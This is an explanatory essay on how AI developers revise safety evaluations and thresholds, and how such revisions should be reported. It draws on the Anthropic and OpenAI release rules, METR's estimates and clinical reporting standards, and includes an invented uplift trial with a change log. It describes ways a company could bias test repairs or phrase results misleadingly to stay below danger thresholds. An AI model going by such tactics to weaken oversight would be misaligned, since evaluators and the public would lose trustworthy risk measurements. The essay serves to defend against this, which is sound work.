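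The paper calls its criteria pre-specified but cites no public, dated record of them, so readers can't check whether the researchers fixed the 10% requirement before collecting data. The researchers expect the thresholds to need recalibration as models improve. That may be reasonable, but without a rule for recalibration, a company could raise a limit because its latest model had reached it.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's release rules

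A company can also keep a threshold but change what happens when a model reaches it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety published a statement in November calling the company unsafe, and the statement's organisers cite that decision among their reasons.

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI-accelerated research progress, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

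Counting expected progress is sensible for a safety rule because it lets a company act before the danger arrives. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could predict slower progress. Outside measurement partly addresses this problem. Five days before the filing, METR had estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up, so the public can check only part of the estimate.

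In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model missed the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Delaying a flagship model is costly, so the decision is good evidence that OpenAI's standards can affect a release. In November, the company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders would need both models' scores on the same tests, and the pass marks for each, to tell whether the later model was better or the standards had become easier.

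### Telling a repair from a moved line

Repairing a model test makes it measure the intended ability more accurately. Changing the pass threshold changes how much of the tested ability, or how much risk, the company will accept. Either change can reverse a verdict, so the reversal alone doesn't show which one the company made.

The best reason to repair a test is a fault that anyone can confirm without knowing which models passed. A hidden test that requires a function name the task never mentions is faulty whichever model takes it, and METR's mistake was in a formula that others can check. A claim that the threshold was too strict is a much weaker reason if the only evidence is that a model failed to meet it.

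It also matters where the evaluator looked for faults. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, of which 10 reject all correct work and 10 accept anything. A model that can solve half of the other 80 scores 50%. The score after repairs depends on which faulty tasks the evaluator finds:

| Tasks removed | Model's score |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Only those that reject correct work | 56% |
| Only those that accept anything | 44% |
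| Both kinds | 50% |

Every removal in the table is justified, but an evaluator who examined only failures would raise the score, and one who examined only passes would lower it. A company that wanted to keep a model below a danger threshold could examine only the passes and lower the score without removing any sound tasks. A fair audit applies the same checks to passes and failures, or to a random sample of both.

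The evaluator can also prevent the new model's score from influencing the repairs by using older models' answers to find faulty tasks, then fixing those tasks before running the new model. If it has already run the new model, it can still rescore the answers on both versions of the test and publish the reason for each changed task. If the two versions give different verdicts, outsiders can examine the tasks responsible. When a company changes how much risk it accepts, there is no faulty task to examine, so it has to justify the change with evidence about the harm the threshold was meant to prevent.

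## How to report a change in an AI safety evaluation

When a company revises a test, outsiders can judge the revision only from what the company publishes about it. Several reporting standards, most of them from medicine, cover part of what outsiders need, but all have gaps that matter for a safety evaluation.

### What the existing standards ask for

CONSORT is the standard checklist for reports of randomized trials, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains its 30 items. SPIRIT is the equivalent checklist for trial protocols, and *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists its 34 items. *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement* and *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (CONSORT-AI) extend the 2010 edition of CONSORT. Two newer documents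 deal with AI evaluations directly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers tests of models alone, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers trials with people.

| Standard | What it asks for | What the item leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 2025, item 10 | Important changes after the trial began, including unplanned outcomes and analyses, with the reason | Results under the original rule |
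| SPIRIT 2025, items 2, 28b and 31 | A version date, who will see interim results, and how the team will communicate important changes | A record of the changes the team later made |
| ACE, item 3c | Important changes outside the planned adaptations, with reasons | Results under the original rule |
| CONSORT-AI, item 5(i) | The version of the AI system, and what changed if it was updated during the trial | How many participants used each version |
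| STREAM, criteria 1(ii) and 6(ii) | Whether the team set its score thresholds before or after the test, and whether it pre-registered what would overturn its conclusion | The old threshold, the date it changed and the result under it |
| *Principles and Guidelines*, guidelines 4, 18 and 26 | A running record of deviations, and both analyses if a metric or the primary outcome changes | What the team had seen before each change |

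Reports of a change can easily leave out what the team had seen of its own results when it made the change. Hopewell and colleagues ask for the timing of each change because one made before unblinding may carry a different risk of bias from one made after it. They quote two reports as good examples. In the first, investigators studying eczema learned from outside research that a smaller improvement than they had assumed could matter to patients. They lowered the difference they wanted to detect from 3 points to 2.5 and raised the target sample from 200 to 303. The passage gives the old and new values, the reason and the consequence, but not whether the investigators had seen any of their own results. The second example is clearer about what had been seen. A monitoring board noticed during a masked analysis that fewer patients were dying than expected, and a separate steering committee then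 added a second main outcome.

AI developers often can't separate these roles so cleanly, because the company that built the model also runs the test. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says the protocol should state who will see outcome data during the trial and who has final authority to change the protocol. It notes that a third of industry trial protocols approved in Denmark in 1994–95 gave the sponsor access to accumulating data. The previous edition of SPIRIT also recommends that an independent party, usually an ethics committee in medicine, review substantive amendments. An AI company testing a model alone may have no such reviewer.

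A team that set its threshold before the test and moved it halfway through could truthfully answer "before" to STREAM's question about when the threshold was set. A footnote in STREAM says teams should acknowledge any later change in how they interpret results, but no criterion requires them to give details. STREAM is stronger on dropped tasks, because a team that ran only part of a test must give the size of the full test and explain how it chose the part. STREAM counts only what appears in the model report, so a change log in a separate repository would earn no credit.

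Researchers don't always follow reporting checklists. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* reports that only 20% of medical AI trials met the CONSORT-AI item on stating the version of the AI algorithm.

### Reporting both analyses, and what a 0.005 level costs

Guideline 18 of *Principles and Guidelines* prohibits changing a metric during a study, but adds that a team should report both the original and the revised analysis if it has to change one. Guideline 26 applies the same rule to the primary outcome. Reporting both analyses is probably the most useful single requirement in any of the standards, because it lets readers see whether the change mattered. The biology trial, for example, disclosed that it had lowered its virus threshold, but readers can't tell how many people would have passed at the old one.

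A team can report both analyses only if it kept the raw measurements. If staff record "pass" or "fail" and discard the number behind it, nobody can apply a different pass mark later. Some changes also prevent a complete original analysis. If a team replaces a task, later participants have no result on the old one, and if it widens its entry rule, the group eligible under the original rule is smaller than planned.

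The same guidelines set a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims. For a simple comparison of two arms, the required number of participants is proportional to

(z₁ + z₂)²

where z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ on the power. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. A two-sided level of 0.05 makes z₁ 1.96, and a level of 0.005 makes it 2.81, so the square rises from about 7.8 to 13.3 and the trial needs 70% more people. At 90% power the increase is 59%.

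The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations if nothing better is known. With 80% power, that requires:

| Effect to detect | People per arm at 0.05 | People per arm at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 standard deviations | 99 | 167 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 175 | 296 |

The biology trial had 153 participants in total. The guidelines estimate that testing whether the effect differs between groups, such as novices and experts, takes about four times as many participants as testing the main effect. For the last row, that means more than 2,000 people. The guidelines allow a less strict level for direct replications and for pre-registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

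In a safety evaluation, the stricter significance level makes most sense for an equivalence test, where it reduces the chance of wrongly declaring a model safe. Suppose 20% of people pass in both arms and the team wants a 90% chance of ruling out a gain of 15 points. The team needs about 122 people per arm at a one-sided level of 0.05 and about 212 at 0.005. The company that wants to claim its model is safe then pays for the extra participants.

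The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines improves research. Simmons and colleagues showed in a simulation that a strict cut-off is weak protection against undisclosed changes.

### Should a team change its protocol at all?

A great advantage of strict adherence is that outsiders can check it by comparing a dated plan with the report, whereas they can't examine the motives of people who departed from the plan. The letters that followed the COMPare audit show how much the starting point for that comparison matters. The investigators of the PATHWAY-2 trial defended their outcomes by saying that they had precisely followed an analysis plan published before unblinding. Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT requires a report to declare any change made to the outcomes after the trial began. The investigators had a fair point, since a change made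 before unblinding usually carries less risk of bias, but readers can't take the timing into account unless the paper mentions the change.

Sticking strictly to the plan is a problem when the plan is wrong, for example when a registered task turns out to be broken. Lakens, and Willroth and Atherton, therefore accept deviations if the researchers explain them and consider how each one affects the test. But this lets the team judge its own reasons, often when it already has some idea of the results, and an intelligent team can find a respectable reason for almost any change. Even the strictest of the 33 guidelines allows necessary changes, so in practice the two camps differ mainly over how much an explanation should count in a team's favour.

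*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues against formal hypothesis tests in uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and success is too hard to measure. It recommends a detailed record of participants' mistakes instead.

In the pilot, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five used ChatGPT and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Even if everyone with ChatGPT had succeeded and everyone else had failed, a two-sided Fisher's exact test would have given a p-value of 0.008, above the 0.005 threshold. But watching people work revealed a problem that a pass rate would have hidden. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The researchers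 switched to a text-based reasoning model. They suggest that refusing to give instructions for specific laboratory equipment could be a safeguard.

The pilot also shows why a company with a threshold needs more than description. Three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished at the first attempt, a gap of 40 percentage points. Within two attempts, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished, a gap of 20 points. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three and two people respectively, also a gap of 20 points. With no primary outcome fixed in advance, a company could pick whichever gap suited it. According to the paper, uplift studies do not currently feed into go/no-go decisions, but a company makes that kind of decision when it considers whether to release a model or add safeguards.

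Choosing the sample size also requires statistical reasoning. The paper suggests at least 100 people in the AI arm if a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, so that the study can detect success that happens about 1% of the time. At that success rate, 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one success. A 95% chance would require 299 people.

Safety evaluations seem to work best with a strict decision rule and a detailed record. The team can then repair a task that the record shows to be faulty, but it has to report how the repair affected the verdict.

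### A worked change log

In the first invented trial, for example, the protocol admitted only adults who had studied no biology since school, and set a pass mark of four steps out of five. The company would report uplift if the p-value was below 0.05, and would add safeguards if the gain was also at least 15 points.

Suppose that only 25 of the first 150 participants (17%) had passed, when the team had expected about 28%. The staff widened the entry rule. After the last participant had finished, a chemist tested the reagent for step 3 and found that the whole batch was inactive. Nobody could have completed that step, so participants had to get all four other steps right to pass. The team dropped step 3 and required three of the remaining four, which allowed one mistake, as the original rule had.

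| | Entry rule | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 March, after 150 of 300 participants | 4 May, after the last participant |
| Old text | "No biology since school" | "At least four of the five steps" |
| New text | "No more than one year of university biology" | "At least three of steps 1, 2, 4 and 5" |
| Reason | Fewer people passing than expected | Inactive reagent in step 3, confirmed without using participants' samples |
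| What had been seen, and by whom | Four staff had seen the overall pass rate; two of them worked in the laboratory and knew who had the model | The chemist and the statistician had seen totals for each step, with both arms combined |
| Who or what it affected | 100 of the last 150 participants, 50 in each arm | Step 3, for all 300 participants |
| Effect on the claim | The overall result no longer describes complete novices | The result covers four steps instead of five |

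The first change was only partly blinded, as the log shows, because two people who helped make it knew which participants had the model and could have formed an impression of how those participants were doing.

Two changes produce four possible analyses, so results "under both rules" need a table of their own:

| Participants | Pass mark | Passed without the model | Passed with the model | Gain in points (95% interval) | p-value | Verdict |
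|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices only | Original | 12 of 100 | 21 of 100 | 9 (−1 to 19) | 0.09 | No uplift reported |
| Everyone | Original | 24 of 150 | 36 of 150 | 8 (−1 to 17) | 0.08 | No uplift reported |
| Novices only | Revised | 20 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 17 (5 to 29) | 0.008 | Uplift, add safeguards |
| Everyone | Revised | 44 of 150 | 62 of 150 | 12 (1 to 23) | 0.03 | Uplift, no safeguards |

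The same trial leads to three different verdicts. The revised pass mark is easy to defend because anyone with a sample of the reagent could confirm the fault. The new entry rule is harder to defend because the reagent had caused the low pass rate, so the team had no need to recruit different people. With the revised mark, 57 of the 200 novices (28.5%) passed, almost exactly what the team had expected. If the staff had checked the totals for each step in March, they would have seen that nobody had completed step 3.

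Including the newcomers then lowered the measured effect, because nearly half of them passed without the model and it raised their pass rate by only 2 points. The result in the third row therefore comes closest to answering the company's original question, and it means safeguards are needed.

The team should have named its main analysis when it changed the entry rule. If it chooses the third row in May, it does so when everyone can already see all four results. That row's result remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, since four times 0.008 is about 0.03, but the interval is wide and the uncorrected p-value is above 0.005. A cautious company would still act on the result.

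With five changes there would be 32 possible analyses, too many to be useful. A team could instead report seven: the original analysis, the final one and one showing the effect of each change by itself. If the company had also updated the model during the trial, the log would need an entry with both version names, the date of the switch and the number of participants who used each version.

### Two ways to report the result

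The company could announce its result like this:

> Our pre-registered trial of 300 people found that uplift from the model was below our threshold for additional safeguards.

A spokesperson could defend every part of that sentence, because the team did pre-register a trial, 300 people took part, and 12 is less than 15. But the company had not registered the entry rule or the pass mark used to get the 12, and the sentence leaves out the result for the people the trial was meant to study. It also presents an estimate as exact. All four intervals in the table include 15 points, so none of the analyses shows that the gain is below the threshold.

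An accurate version is longer:

> Among 200 complete novices, access to the model raised the pass rate from 20% to 37%, a gain of 17 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 29). This is above our 15-point threshold, so we are adding safeguards. Across all 300 participants, including 100 with some university biology whom we admitted after changing the entry rule, the gain was 12 points (1 to 23). We dropped one step from the pass mark because of a faulty reagent. Under the original pass mark, the novices' gain was 9 points (−1 to 19).

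*Principles and Guidelines* offers a template for such claims that includes the population, the form of AI access, the effect with its interval, the comparison, the period and the limits of the finding. The template doesn't cover rules that changed after the study began. One more sentence describing the change would be enough, as long as it appears next to the result and not in an appendix.

### When the details are hazardous

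A company can't always publish a log this detailed. The invented procedure was harmless, but a real task might describe a step in making a weapon. Even a table of results by step could reveal where novices usually get stuck. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lets a company leave out hazardous details if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes a statement from that party in the model report.

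Most of the log can stay public, because dates, the number of people affected, who had seen which results and the overall pass rates under each rule will seldom help an attacker. The old and new wording of a task might help one, so the company can replace that wording with a label and a general reason, such as "task 14, faulty answer key".

A sealed record lets the company prove later that it has not rewritten the hidden parts. Before the test, the company runs the full protocol through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string somewhere that records the date. The string reveals nothing useful about the protocol, but changing a single word of the file would produce a different one. A reviewer who later receives the file can repeat the calculation and check that the strings match. The company should seal each amendment in the same way,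 before it analyses the results by arm.

A company could seal ten protocols with different thresholds and later reveal the most convenient one, so it should number its records and account for all of them. If a sealed file contains little more than a threshold between 1 and 100, an outsider could hash every possibility until one matched. Adding a long random code to the file prevents that. A hash can show that a file existed by a certain date, but not what the staff had already seen by then.

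Giving the protocol directly to a reviewer solves some of these problems. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a company, before testing, tells the British and American government institutes that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is a gain of at least 30 percentage points among novices. If the company later raised that figure to 35, the institutes would know, even if the public never saw the rule.

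In their statement, the reviewer should say whether they read the old and new text of every changed task, checked the dates and access records, and recalculated the results under both rules. They should also say whether each hidden change repaired a fault or relaxed a standard, since outsiders most need to know this and can't work it out for themselves.

A reviewer still depends on what the company provides, and the company may be paying for the review. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for disclosure of any support from a company whose product is being evaluated, and of who had authority over the design, analysis and publication. The reviewer also needs the right to publish a disagreement without the company's approval, or the public will see only favorable reviews.
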